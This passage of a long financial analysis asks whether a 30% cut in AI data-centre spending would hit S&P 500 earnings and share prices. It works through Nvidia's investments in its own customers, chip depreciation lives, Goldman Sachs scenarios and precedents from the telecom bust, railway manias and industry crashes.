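Suppose that all $10 billion of Nvidia's investment came back to it in this way. At last quarter's gross margin of about 75%, the chips would cost Nvidia about $2.5 billion to supply, and it would report a gross profit of about $7.5 billion. It would also own a stake in Anthropic that it had bought for $10 billion. If Anthropic does well, Nvidia will have bought that stake very cheaply. If Anthropic fails, Nvidia will have to write off the stake, and the profit it reported earlier will have come from its own money.

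Critics, including Michael Burry, object that such sales look like independent demand even though the seller has partly paid for them. The headline of an August article that Lange links to describes Burry's view as a "circular financing web" with Nvidia in the middle. That month, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing". She also told analysts that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments came to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

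Nvidia can reasonably defend the Anthropic deal. The $10 billion it agreed to invest is less than 9% of one quarter's revenue, so the deal can't explain much of Nvidia's growth. Anthropic now owes Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, three times what Microsoft and Nvidia together agreed to invest, so it will have to get the rest from customers or other investors. That seems manageable, since its customers paid it $17 billion last quarter.

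The defence is weaker for OpenAI, whose revenue doesn't cover its costs. Nvidia's credit support for the OpenAI campus in Ohio could reach $105 billion, close to three months of Nvidia's revenue. A supplier that guarantees a customer's debts helps it borrow from lenders who might otherwise refuse, and pays only if the customer can't. If that happened, Nvidia's chip orders would probably be falling too, so it could lose sales and have to pay out on its guarantees in the same year.

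Microsoft sells cloud services to OpenAI and owns part of it. Lange reports that Microsoft's stake went from a $3.1 billion loss to a $207 million gain over the year, which improved the company's results by $3.3 billion. Trouble at OpenAI could therefore reduce Microsoft's profits through both lower cloud sales and a less valuable stake.

### Interest rates and opposition to data centres

Rising interest rates are a fairly small threat to AI spending at the largest companies. Slok estimates that hyperscalers are issuing $700 billion of bonds this year. One extra percentage point of interest on those bonds would cost them $7 billion a year, less than 1% of what the top five will spend on capital projects. Higher rates would affect neoclouds more because they borrow a larger share of what they spend. Simoudis also warned that higher rates could hurt Anthropic, which has shifted some of its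 expenses into debt.

If local opposition leads a town to ban a data centre or refuse it a power connection, the company doesn't spend the money, but its customers still want the capacity. The delays that Bianchi predicted on Eisman's podcast would therefore leave spending below plan without reducing demand. Chip makers would sell less for a while, but the owners of existing data centres could charge more, so this kind of cut would harm the hyperscalers much less than one caused by a lack of customers.

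### The evidence that capacity is short

For now, most of the evidence shows that customers want more computing than they can get. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, grew 48% last quarter (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*), and revenue at Amazon's AWS grew 39%. According to Patience, both companies say they can't add capacity fast enough.

A company with too few customers has an obvious reason to claim that it lacks computing capacity, so prices are better evidence of a shortage. Anthropic spent $5 billion last quarter on computing under short-term commitments, and says in its filing that this costs "significantly more" than comparable computing under its multi-year contracts. A glut would first lower short-term rental prices, because owners of idle chips would cut their prices to rent them out. A buyer as large as Anthropic would be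 unlikely to have paid a premium if idle chips had been easy to find.

Rapid cloud growth can't fully dispel Eisman's worry about two customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, because some of that growth comes from them. Microsoft's total revenue rose by about $14.7 billion over the year, and OpenAI paid it $10 billion in the latest quarter. Unless OpenAI was already paying nearly that much a year ago, it must account for a good part of the increase. The same goes for Amazon, which supplies both companies.

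There is some evidence of demand from ordinary businesses. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of pay-per-use customers for Microsoft's Copilot assistant rose by more than 75% in the quarter, and that the use of paid credits for AI agents on its GitHub coding service more than doubled. But usage-based billing is fairly new for these products, so the percentages may start from a small base. Anthropic's 11,900 customers that each spend at least $100,000 a year are firmer evidence, because the total they pay is known and large.

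All of this concerns demand in 2026, while the evidence for 2028 consists of forecasts and contracts. Patience writes that in Futurum's model, demand for memory chips exceeds supply into 2028, but any such forecast assumes that the companies ordering memory carry out their plans. Contracts are better evidence, and Anthropic's are firm enough that its suppliers can rely on them as long as it stays solvent. OpenAI's are larger and harder to judge. It plans to go public in 2027, and the filing should show how much of its $730 billion in contracts it could cancel or postpone.

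## How lower spending would reach profits and share prices

A 30% fall in AI spending would probably take less than 10% off the S&P 500's earnings in the first year. Suppliers would lose sales immediately, while their customers would still be deducting the cost of earlier purchases from their profits. For the index to fall much more than 10%, investors would also have to pay a lower multiple of the remaining earnings. The size of that drop in the multiple would depend mostly on why companies had cut their spending.

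### Revenue at once, cost over five years

A supplier records the price of a chip as revenue on delivery. The buyer deducts part of the cost from its profit each year over the chip's expected life, as depreciation. The combined profits of an index that contains both companies therefore include the revenue years before most of the cost.

Suppose buyers start spending 100 a year on chips, suppliers keep 60 of it as profit, and the chips depreciate over five years. In the first year, suppliers earn 60 and buyers record 20 in depreciation, so combined profits rise by 40. In the table, spending stays at 100 for three years and then falls by 30%. The figures exclude taxes and whatever buyers earn by using the chips.

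| Year | Spending | Suppliers' profit | Buyers' depreciation | Combined effect | Combined effect without the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 20 | +40 | +40 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 40 | +20 | +20 |
| 3 | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 70 | 42 | 74 | −32 | −20 |
| 5 | 70 | 42 | 88 | −46 | −40 |
| 6 | 70 | 42 | 82 | −40 | −40 |

The cut lowers suppliers' profits by 18 a year. Buyers' depreciation falls by only 6 in year 4, 12 in year 5 and 18 in year 6, as smaller purchases replace larger ones in their accounts. Combined profits are therefore 12 lower in year 4 than they would have been without the cut, 6 lower in year 5 and the same in year 6. From year 7 they are higher, because buyers are paying for fewer chips and suppliers avoid the cost of making them.

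The bigger change in the table happens when spending stops growing. Even without the cut, a gain of 40 in year 1 becomes a loss of 40 by year 5, which the buyers have to make up with revenue from the chips. AI's contribution to profit growth can therefore shrink while spending is still rising. EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026) reports that the bank expects investment to rise from $1.1 trillion this year to $1.8 trillion in 2027. But Goldman expects the boost from AI investment, measured by its year-over-year change as a share of the economy, to peak in the first half of 2027.

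The hyperscalers' depreciation is already growing. AdvisorAnalyst's *The AI Capex Boom's Hidden Tax on S&P 500 Profitability*, an account of Goldman research from June, puts it at 7% of their revenue in 2022 and 12% in 2027. So far, revenue from customers has covered the increase. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Disruptive Technology* found that cloud profit margins were stable or higher in the latest results it covers, through July, even as capital spending rose.

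Some of the cost of AI chips has not yet reduced profits. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, points to an account called "construction in progress", where companies record chips that they haven't yet plugged in. Depreciation starts only when the equipment enters service, which may take 18 months, according to a summary of a July podcast in Pod Street Week (2026). Chips bought in 2026 may therefore not reduce profits until 2027 or 2028, even if the company stops buying more.

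### How long the chips last

The example assumes that chips last five years, and Michael Burry thinks the hyperscalers assume lives that are too long. A $30,000 chip adds $5,000 to annual expenses if the company depreciates it over six years, and $10,000 if it does so over three. The total expense is the same, but the longer schedule makes early profits look better. With three-year lives, the buyers in the table would record depreciation of 100 in year 3 instead of 60, and the combined effect would be −40 instead of zero.

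In November 2025, Burry argued that the big cloud companies depreciate Nvidia's products over five or six years, even though new products make older ones obsolete in two to three. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that by 2028 Oracle would overstate its profits by about 27% and Meta by about 21%.

Nvidia replied in a memo to analysts that month that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years because the chips last that long. It said its A100 chips, released in 2020, were still heavily used. Cloud companies disagree on the figure. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the estimated life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

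Nvidia's evidence comes from a shortage, when owners can find customers for almost any working chip. Anthropic was paying extra for short-term computing as recently as last quarter. If capacity became plentiful, owners would switch off their oldest chips first, because those use more electricity for the same work. They would then have to write down the value of those chips. Chip lives could therefore prove shorter just when spending fell, adding write-downs to the losses in the table.

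Burry's estimate of $176 billion works out to about $59 billion a year, less than 2% of what S&P 500 companies are likely to earn in 2027. The estimate would be higher now because spending plans have grown a great deal since he made it, but most of the damage would still fall on a few companies.

Short chip lives would also give suppliers some protection. A company that wants to keep its capacity constant has to replace a third of its chips every year if they last three years, but only a sixth if they last six. If Burry is right, hyperscalers are less profitable than they look, but replacement orders would keep Nvidia's sales from falling as far, at least while customers want the capacity.

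The case against the build-out doesn't depend on Burry's view of depreciation. According to Pod Street Week, Chanos assumes a ten-year life in his own models, to be conservative, and still finds most data centres uneconomic.

### Goldman Sachs's estimates of the loss

In early December, Goldman's strategists, led by Ben Snider, forecast that the index's earnings per share would grow by about 30% in 2026, 18% in 2027 and 11% in 2028, reaching $460 in 2028. The average analyst forecast for that year is $499, about 8% higher.

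东方财富网's *2028年是AI拐点？* (2026) reports that the $460 is the bank's base case. In it, AI spending continues to support profits but by a shrinking amount, chip makers' margins slip slightly in 2028, and earnings elsewhere hold up but fall short of the consensus. The base case doesn't assume that AI spending stops growing, and the strategists warned that a fall in spending or a slump in chip margins would do more damage.

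Goldman's $460 forecast is also less pessimistic than the 8% gap suggests, because it allows for little more than analysts' usual optimism. By Goldman's count, earnings over the past 35 years have usually come in 5% to 10% below what analysts expected two years earlier.

In September Goldman estimated a worse case. S&P 500 earnings would be about 10% lower if AI investment cooled, or if more supply or new technology pushed down chip prices, 东方财富网 reported at the time. A 10% cut to the bank's 2028 forecast gives $414 a share, almost the same as the $415 it expects for 2027, so earnings would barely change in 2028.

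According to 金融界's *AI资本开支见顶，全球股市盈利“换挡”! 高盛给出2027年三大主线* (2026), Goldman expects hyperscalers' capital spending to add 12 percentage points to the index's earnings growth in 2026 and 9 points in 2027, when it forecasts total growth of 16%. As a rough estimate, if AI spending stopped growing and those 9 points were lost, earnings would grow 7% in 2027 and end up about 8% below forecast. The loss could be larger, because the contribution from spending would turn negative as depreciation caught up.

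(Goldman's growth rates vary between notes, largely because some include gains on stakes in private AI companies. EconoTimes' *Goldman Sachs Sets 8,700 S&P 500 Target as 2027 Earnings Growth Slows* (2026) gives 36% for 2026 and 11% for 2027. The forecast of $460 for 2028 is the same in September and December.)

A calculation from the spending side gives smaller losses. Suppose the five hyperscalers plan to spend Ehsan's $1.3 trillion in 2027, and suppliers keep 41% of each dollar as net profit, the margin AdvisorAnalyst gives for chip companies. Suppose also that buyers spread the cost over five years and pay 20% tax on what they save. With earnings of $415 a share, the index's companies would together earn roughly $3.5 trillion.

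| Meaning of a 30% fall | Shortfall from plan | Suppliers' lost profit | Buyers' saving | Net loss as a share of index earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% below 2026 spending | $740bn | $303bn | $118bn | 5% |
| 30% below planned spending | $390bn | $160bn | $62bn | 3% |
| Growth rate 30% lower | $150bn | $62bn | $24bn | 1% |

These estimates partly overstate the losses, because builders earn much less than 41% and some big suppliers, such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, aren't in the index. But they also leave out any fall in chip prices, which would make the losses larger. If suppliers' net margin also dropped by 10 points on spending of $910 billion, they would lose another $91 billion, almost as much as the net loss from the lower spending. That probably explains why Goldman's September figure, which allows for cheaper chips, is higher.

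Fred Hickey, who edits the newsletter *The High-Tech Strategist*, thinks the boom has inflated earnings as well as prices. By his calculation, first-quarter earnings growth drops to single digits without the surge in suppliers' earnings and the one-time gains on stakes in AI companies. His calculation probably understates the strength of the rest of the index, because it removes the suppliers' profits but seems to leave in the depreciation that their customers bear. *When will AI start boosting corporate earnings?* (2026) reports that earnings at the median company outside energy grew by 14% in the second quarter.

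All of these estimates are less precise than they look. A year ago, Snider's team expected earnings to rise by 12% in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman’s Snider Sees S&P 500 Profits Jumping 12% on AI, Economy* (2025). The current forecast of about 30% would put earnings about 16% above that path, an error larger than the entire change in the September scenario. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the team also expected growth in AI capital spending to start slowing in 2026, but the hyperscalers have since raised their spending plans.

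### Lower earnings and a lower multiple

If earnings and the price-to-earnings multiple each fell 10%, the index would fall 19%. The multiple usually falls first, because investors can change what they will pay for a dollar of earnings on the day a company announces a spending cut, while the lost sales take months to appear in suppliers' accounts.

A small change in expected growth can have a large effect on share prices. By a standard formula, a share's fair price-to-earnings multiple is roughly the fraction of earnings the company pays out, divided by the return investors require minus the growth they expect. With invented figures of 70% for the payout, 9% for the return and 5% for growth, the multiple is 17.5 (0.70 ÷ 0.04). If expected growth slips to 4.5% and investors think the change is permanent, the multiple drops to 15.6, which lowers the share's fair price by 11% even if current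 earnings stay the same.

When Goldman examined a possible AI slowdown in September 2025, it saw lower growth expectations as the main danger. Edwards (2025), in *When AI’s ‘inevitable slowdown’ comes it could tank S&P 500’s valuation multiple*, reports that a major cut in AI investment could lower the S&P 500's valuation multiple by up to 20%. In Goldman's extreme scenario, the hyperscalers cut their capital spending back to 2022 levels. The lost revenue would equal only 30% of the $1 trillion in sales growth that Goldman expected for the index the following year (Fortune, 2025). A return to 2022 levels would remove far more revenue today, because the hyperscalers' budgets have grown so much.

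Much of the possible fall in the multiple has already happened. The index traded at 21 times expected earnings in June 2026, as it had a year before, and a 20% fall would take that multiple to just under 17. In early December the index stood at about 7,380, according to 24/7 Wall St., or 17.8 times Goldman's 2027 earnings forecast of $415. 中金在线's *高盛：2028年盈利担忧正在压制估值* (2026) reports Goldman's view that a multiple of 17 would be reasonable, at current interest rates and inflation, if companies' return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) fell from its record high to its ten-year average.

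The next table shows where the index would stand at the end of 2027, when investors will be pricing it on expected 2028 earnings. The percentages are changes from 7,380.

| Expected 2028 earnings per share | Multiple of 19 | Multiple of 17 | Multiple of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $499 (consensus) | 9,481 (+28%) | 8,483 (+15%) | 7,485 (+1%) |
| $460 (Goldman's base case) | 8,740 (+18%) | 7,820 (+6%) | 6,900 (−7%) |
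| $414 (10% below the base case) | 7,866 (+7%) | 7,038 (−5%) | 6,210 (−16%) |

Goldman's target of 8,700 for November 2027 is close to the base case at a multiple of 19. With earnings 10% lower, the index would lose only 5% if the multiple held at 17. A 20% fall from its early December level would require both the lower earnings and a multiple of about 14. That could happen in a panic, but only if investors expected much worse than a pause in data centre building.

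Multiples can also fall while earnings forecasts rise. At the end of March, the S&P 500 was 9% below its January peak, and its multiple had dropped from 21 to about 19 in a month. Newsquawk's *Goldman Sachs says Q1 earnings to test whether strong EPS can steady* (2026) links these declines to oil prices, interest rates and politics, and notes that analysts had raised their 2026 earnings forecasts by 3%. So if the multiple fell when AI spending was cut, the fall could have other causes.

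Bivens, of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that a return to a more normal multiple would reduce household and other wealth by about $10 trillion if the adjustment came entirely through share prices. That estimate was about valuations in general, not the effect of a cut in AI spending.

### The case for a moderate slowdown

Eisman reportedly thinks a slowdown of 10% to 30% would be good for the market, and the worked example supports part of his case. When the buyers cut spending from 100 to 70, their reported profit rises by only 6 in the first year, but they keep 30 more in cash. That cash would help companies such as Alphabet, which now spend more cash than their operations bring in.

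Hyperscalers would also need to borrow less. Wallstreetcn's *Concerns Over Trillion-Dollar AI Capex* (2026) cites Goldman's estimate that they will raise $400 billion of new debt by 2027 to cover their funding gap. If the top five spent 30% less next year than Ehsan expects, they would save $390 billion, nearly the same amount.

Companies also lose less if customers disappear after a slower boom. Suppose one group of companies spends 100, 150 and 225 in successive years and another spends 100, 120 and 144. With five-year depreciation, the first group still has 310 of cost to charge against profit at the end of the third year, and the second has 227. If spending then drops back to 100, suppliers' yearly profits fall by 75 in the first case and by 26 in the second. This is the best argument for Eisman's view, because the slowdown he hopes for would make a later crash smaller.

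Whether shareholders gain from spending cuts depends on what the cancelled projects would have earned. Chanos calculates that the hyperscalers' return on each new dollar of investment fell from about 40% to about 20% in 18 months, and he thinks it is heading for 10%. Cancelling projects that would return 20% means losing good investments, but if they would return only 10%, shareholders could earn nearly as much elsewhere. Companies that cut sensibly would also cancel their worst projects first. In January, Goldman estimated that big technology companies would need more than $1 trillion of yearly profit to keep their returns on capital at past levels, and every increase in spending since then has raised the profit they need.

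A few market moves have tested this idea on a small scale. On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development of the most powerful models, an index of chip shares fell 5.4% while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose. Mark (2026), in *The AI slowdown could be good for some AI stocks*, interprets this as fear that spending would grow more slowly. Chanos described a similar day in July, when chip shares fell 3% and the hyperscalers gained 3% or more. Microsoft's shares also rose both times it lowered its spending forecast this year.

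Hickey also cites Meta as a precedent, as its shares rallied after it halted its $85 billion metaverse programme. That comparison is weaker because a large part of Meta's present value may rest on AI. Few investors believed in the metaverse, so ending it cut costs without much reducing their hopes for future profits.

These episodes suggest that a moderate slowdown would move value from companies that sell equipment to those that buy it. Chip makers would lose the most, followed by makers of memory, networking and electrical equipment. Hyperscalers with other profitable businesses would gain, and so would their bondholders. If so, the suppliers Eisman preferred in June would be poor investments during the slowdown he now hopes for.

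Hyperscalers' gains from lower spending depend on customers still wanting AI. They would keep those gains if construction delays held up spending, or if they and their rivals all cut back to protect cash. But if OpenAI or ordinary businesses stopped buying, cloud revenue would fall while depreciation on existing equipment continued, and few investors would value the shares more highly for the extra cash flow.

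Chip makers as a group make up a little under a fifth of the S&P 500, and so do the four largest hyperscalers combined. If chip shares fell 20%, the hyperscalers rose 5% and all other shares stayed flat, the index would fall about 2.7%. Chip shares alone would have to fall by more than half to cause a 10% drop in the index, but a fall of about 28% in both groups would have the same effect.

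## What earlier investment booms show

The telecoms bust of the early 2000s is the closest precedent for what Eisman fears, although the companies that paid for that boom were much weaker than Microsoft or Alphabet. North American phone companies cut their capital spending by 28% in 2001, close to the 30% in the headline about Eisman, and cut it further in the next two years. An S&P 500 fund lost almost half its value between 2000 and 2002. But shares began to fall months before spending did, so an investor who waited for the cuts would have sold late.

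### How far telecoms spending fell

*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the start of the telecom boom to 1997, when new technology and new regulations made future demand very hard to predict. Light Reading's *Optical Oracle* reported that by 2000 carriers (companies that run telephone and data networks) had increased equipment spending by 250%, much faster than their revenue or profits grew. That is about 52% a year, slightly slower than this year's growth in spending at the four largest hyperscalers.

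In the telecom bust, carriers' capital spending fell from $92 billion in 2000 to about $66 billion in 2001, according to figures from the research firm RHK in Lightwave's *North American service-provider capital expenditures to rebound in 2003* (2002). RHK expected $53 billion in 2002 and a recovery starting no later than early 2003. Instead, spending fell another 22% in 2003, according to a different firm's count reported by Network World. Noam (2006) estimates that the industry's capital investment halved before it stabilised in 2004.

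Official data are consistent with RHK's figure of 28% for the first cut. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, *Investment Patterns by Type and Industry*, McCarthy (2003) found that US investment in equipment and software fell by almost 9% in 2001, after inflation. The telephone industry accounted for a little more than 2 of those percentage points but had made less than a tenth of the investment beforehand, so its own spending must have fallen by more than a fifth.

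Even after that cut, phone companies were investing heavily by their own past standards, which left plenty of room for more cuts. In 2000 they had invested almost 33% of the value of their existing capital, compared with 15% to 20% in the 1980s and early 1990s. In 2001 the rate was still above its average for 1970 to 1998.

McCarthy also compared 54 industries and found that those that invested most in the late 1990s generally cut investment most in 2001. If an industry's investment rate was 10 percentage points higher during the boom, it fell by about 2.5 points more in the bust. McCarthy couldn't tell whether these industries had bought too much equipment or had simply become less optimistic about growth. Either way, the pattern suggests that the companies raising their AI budgets fastest today could make the deepest cuts later.

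### The order of events

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1998 | US carriers' revenue peaked |
| March 2000 | The S&P 500 and telecoms equipment shares peaked |
| Second half of 2000 | The boom in US equipment investment ended |
| February to April 2001 | Cisco's quarterly sales fell 30% |
| October 2002 | The S&P 500 reached its low |
| 2003 | North American carriers were still cutting their spending |

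Telecom carriers kept increasing their capital spending for two years after their revenue peaked, according to Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*. They could do this only because investors and lenders supplied the money. Computers and software weakened earlier. In 2000, they contributed half as much to investment growth as in 1999, while communications equipment contributed more than half of the year's total growth, by McCarthy's figures. In 2001, communications equipment was the biggest cause of the decline in technology investment.

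The shares of equipment makers fell much earlier. The Dallas Fed reports that an S&P index of these companies dropped 86% between March 2000 and September 2001. If AI follows the same order, many chip shares would have their worst months well before chip sales have their worst quarter. The hyperscalers' spending reports in January and February may therefore be useful evidence about the economy but a poor guide to when to sell shares.

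### Cisco, Nortel and Lucent

Cisco, Nortel and Lucent sold the equipment for the boom, much as Nvidia sells the chips for this one. All three suffered to different degrees.

| Company | Revenue in the boom | Revenue afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | $22.3bn (fiscal 2001) | $18.9bn (fiscal 2002) | −15% |
| Nortel | $28.0bn (2000) | $10.2bn (2003) | −64% |
| Lucent | $38.3bn (fiscal 1999) | $8.8bn (fiscal 2006) | −77% |

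Cisco's sales fell suddenly in the bust, from $6.7 billion in the quarter ending January 2001 to $4.7 billion in the next, when the company lost $2.7 billion. Its yearly figures don't show this drop, because sales for the fiscal year ending July 2001 were still 18% higher than the year before.

Much of that loss came from parts that Cisco no longer needed. Components had been scarce, so the company had stockpiled them and signed commitments to buy more. When demand collapsed, it took a $2.25 billion charge, according to its 2001 annual report. That was about a third of its sales in the quarter to January. The same share of Nvidia's quarterly sales would be $39 billion, only a tenth of what Nvidia has promised its suppliers.

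Cisco's market value fell 88%, from more than $500 billion in March 2000 to about $60 billion in October 2002, according to *Critical infrastructure for the AI era* (Estrada, 2026). Its sales were $18.9 billion in both fiscal 2000 and fiscal 2002, but investors were no longer willing to pay the more than 200 times earnings they had paid at the peak. The shares did not regain their 2000 high until December 2025, when revenue was nearly five times its 1999 level, according to Slashdot's *Cisco Stock Hits New All-Time High* (2025).

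Nortel's business shrank much more, and the company later went bankrupt. CRN's *Nortel Reports Sharp Revenue Drop; New CEO Eyes Recovery* gives its revenue for 2000, and Nortel's *Form 10-K* gives its revenue for 2003. The percentage change is approximate because Nortel restated its accounts for earlier years in the 10-K.

Lucent had been the world's largest telecoms equipment company. *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, by Lazonick and March, reports that its workforce fell from 153,000 in 1999 to 29,800 in 2006, the year Alcatel took it over. The bust was only part of the reason. Lucent also spun off several businesses, which reduced its revenue even though those businesses carried on, and Nortel had beaten it to market with faster optical equipment in 1999, as Knowledge at Wharton noted.

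The equipment makers had also lent money to their customers. Lucent committed to $5.7 billion of customer credit in 2000, and Nortel's commitments stood at $4.1 billion at the end of that year, according to eWeek's *Vendor Financing Backfires*. NETtel, which had $150 million of credit from Nortel, went bankrupt in October 2000. The highest bid for all of its assets was $21.4 million, so Nortel could have recovered at most 14% of the loan if NETtel had drawn all of it.

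Nvidia may be taking a larger risk of this kind than Lucent did. Lucent's credit commitments equaled about 15% of its 1999 revenue. Nvidia's support for OpenAI's Ohio campus alone could reach 23% of a year's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Nvidia is far more profitable than Lucent was, so it could absorb a bigger loss, but it has concentrated much of the risk in one customer.

### The S&P 500 after 2000

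Two other sources support Phillips's figures for an index fund, a 47.5% loss and 6.6 years to recover with dividends reinvested. Kiplinger's *How Bad Can It Get?* reports that the index fell 47% between 24 March 2000 and 9 October 2002 and recovered in October 2006. Palisades Hudson's *Back On Top* reports that, without dividends, the index fell 49% and did not pass its old record until 2007.

The 6.6 years run from the peak, but most of that time came after the market had stopped falling. A fund that loses 47.5% has to gain 90% to recover. Anyone who bought at the peak and waited to break even had about a year before the next bear market began in October 2007.

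Telecoms spending can't explain the whole fall. The United States had a recession in 2001, the attacks of 11 September closed the stock market for several days, and accounting scandals at Enron and the phone company WorldCom made investors doubt other companies' profits. Many shares had also been extremely expensive. The S&P 500's loss therefore shows what can happen when an investment bust coincides with high share prices and a recession, but it isn't an estimate of what a 30% spending cut would do by itself.

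### The railways

Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was much larger relative to the economy than the AI boom is today. Economic historians usually estimate that railway investment peaked in 1847 at about 7% of national income. The five largest cloud companies will spend nearly $800 billion this year, roughly 2.5% of US output, and some of that money goes abroad.

British railway shares peaked in 1845, two years before railway investment did, and had lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Shareholders had typically paid only part of the price when they bought, and the companies demanded the rest in instalments as they built the lines. Construction therefore continued while the shares fell, and many investors had to find more money. AI companies' purchase commitments could similarly keep money flowing into data centres after investors have lost their enthusiasm.

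The history of American railways shows that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds. The investor Paul Kedrosky, a guest on *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question* (Thompson, 2026), estimates that owners eventually abandoned about half the track laid in the peak building periods of the mid-19th century. Many builders had accepted early losses because they expected to be among the few survivors, and Kedrosky sees the same hope in AI companies today. The overbuilding contributed to a series of crashes from 1873 onwards.

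Kedrosky's figures put railways at just over 60% of the US stock market's value by 1900, decades after the crash of 1873. Eisman gives about the same share for AI. A single industry can dominate the market for a long time, so a 60% share is of little use in predicting when a fall will come.

### Why Meta's shares rose when it cut spending

Meta's shares almost tripled in 2023, the year it cut its capital spending. In October 2022 it forecast capital spending of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023, and its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. In November it lowered the top of that range to $37 billion and announced 11,000 job cuts. In February 2023 it lowered the range to between $30 billion and $33 billion, and the shares rose 23%. It spent about $28 billion that year, 12% less than in 2022.

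The spending cut only partly explained the rise. Meta also announced a $40 billion share buyback on the same day in February, and its advertising business recovered during the year. But investors welcomed evidence that the company would spend less freely on projects they doubted, and they may have similar doubts now. Kedrosky estimates that in early 2024 each dollar of AI spending a company announced added two dollars to its market value, and that by late 2025 such announcements were lowering share prices.

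The rest of the industry didn't copy Meta. Demand for AI chips rose sharply in 2023, and Nvidia's shares more than tripled, so Meta saved money without weakening its suppliers or casting doubt on the market for AI. Meta's success is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft cut their spending at the same time.

A 30% cut by one of the four largest hyperscalers would hurt suppliers less than the same cut by all four, partly because it would remove less spending. Meta accounted for about a sixth of the group's spending last quarter. If only Meta cut its budget by 30%, the group's total would fall by about 5%, and other companies might buy the chips Meta gave up. If all four made that cut, few buyers would be large enough to replace them, and suppliers would have to lower both prices and output.

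One company may cut spending because it has planned badly or lost customers to a rival. But if all four cut, and no shared obstacle such as an electricity shortage explains it, investors will suspect that demand is lacking and mark down the hyperscalers' own shares too.

### How often booming industries crash

Famous busts are a biased sample because people write fewer books about industries whose shares doubled and then kept rising. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) avoids this bias by looking for every sharp rise in a US industry's shares between 1928 and 2012, whatever happened next. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble in advance.

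Greenwood and colleagues found 40 cases in which an industry's shares returned at least 100% in two years and beat the market by at least 100 percentage points. The shares also had to have returned at least 50% over five years, which excluded most recoveries from a slump. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 40% from any point in the following two years, and 21 of the 40 industries crashed.

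| Industry's return above the market over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Results from other countries were similar, with 53 crashes after 107 sharp rises. But the cases are not all independent. Four of the 21 US crashes belonged to the boom of the late 1920s, for example, and another four to the dot-com bubble.

Betting against these industries wasn't profitable on average, even though the odds of a crash were good. Their shares gained an average of 7% in the next year and were flat over two years, because the industries that didn't crash returned 46%. The industries that crashed rose another 30% first, peaking after about six months. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999 and then more than doubled before they fell 68%. Eisman's rule against shorting a share just because it is expensive fits this evidence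 well.

The crashes were usually fast. In 17 of the 21, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month. The wider market returned an average of −13% over the two years. That average supports Eisman's fear that trouble in one industry can spread to an index fund. But it covers a fixed period, so it doesn't measure how far the market fell from its peak.

AI shares have probably risen enough to meet the test. The 48 companies that Empirical Research Partners lists as beneficiaries of AI spending have beaten the market by 174 percentage points since the start of 2024. However, that period is nearly three years, while the test uses two, and the firm chose its list knowing which companies had benefited. If AI had barely met the test, its chance of a crash would be about even. This is higher than the 30% that Eisman gives his bear case, but his bear case also requires a recession and a crash in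 the whole market.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that price rises were more likely to end in a crash when companies were selling new shares, volatility was increasing, prices were accelerating, shares in young companies were outperforming those in old ones and the whole market's earnings multiple was rising. In the US data, fast sales growth did not help to identify which rises would avoid a crash. That weakens a common defence of AI shares, that the companies' revenue is real and growing quickly.

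By these signs, the evidence on AI is mixed. Companies including Alphabet and Anthropic have sold a lot of shares, but the S&P 500's multiple was the same in June 2026 as a year earlier. In a doomed boom, it typically rises.

Kedrosky says that an AI boom that did not end in a bust would be a first in modern economic history. If "bust" means a quick crash in share prices, that is too strong, since 19 of the 40 industries went at least two years without one. His claim is more plausible for huge infrastructure projects such as canals, railways and fibre-optic networks, which are fewer and tend to rely on borrowed money.

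### Where the comparison with AI holds

The companies buying AI chips are in much better financial health than the carriers were, as Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Why This Isn't the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026). WorldCom had $40 billion of debt, while today's technology giants have hundreds of billions of dollars on their balance sheets. Casado's firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in reassuring people, but the contrast is real. Noam puts the telecoms industry's debts at more than $1 trillion worldwide, and many carriers had to cut spending because they couldn't borrow any more.

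The argument works for Microsoft and Alphabet but much less well for Oracle, the neoclouds and OpenAI, which need outside money to meet their commitments. Strong buyers also don't always protect their suppliers' shareholders. Cisco survived the dot-com bust and returned to profit within a year, but its shares took 25 years to recover.

The hyperscalers are also spending a larger share of their revenue than the carriers did. Worldwide, carriers' capital spending peaked at 31% of revenue in 2000 and had fallen to about 20% by 2002, according to Lightwave's *Service provider capex spending remains cautious, says Instat/MDR* (2003). Microsoft's capital spending, including finance leases, was 49% of its revenue last quarter. Its high profit margins let it sustain this for longer than a phone company could, but they also mean it could free up a lot of cash by stopping.

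Nvidia's shares look much cheaper than Cisco's did when compared with profit, but less so when compared with sales. In December 2025 Nvidia traded at about 45 times its past earnings and 24 times its yearly sales, while Cisco at its peak traded at more than 200 times earnings and 31 times sales. The earnings multiples differ more because Nvidia keeps more than half of its revenue as profit, whereas Cisco kept about 14% in fiscal 2000. Nvidia's lower earnings multiple is therefore reassuring only if its margins last, and a glut of chips would threaten them.

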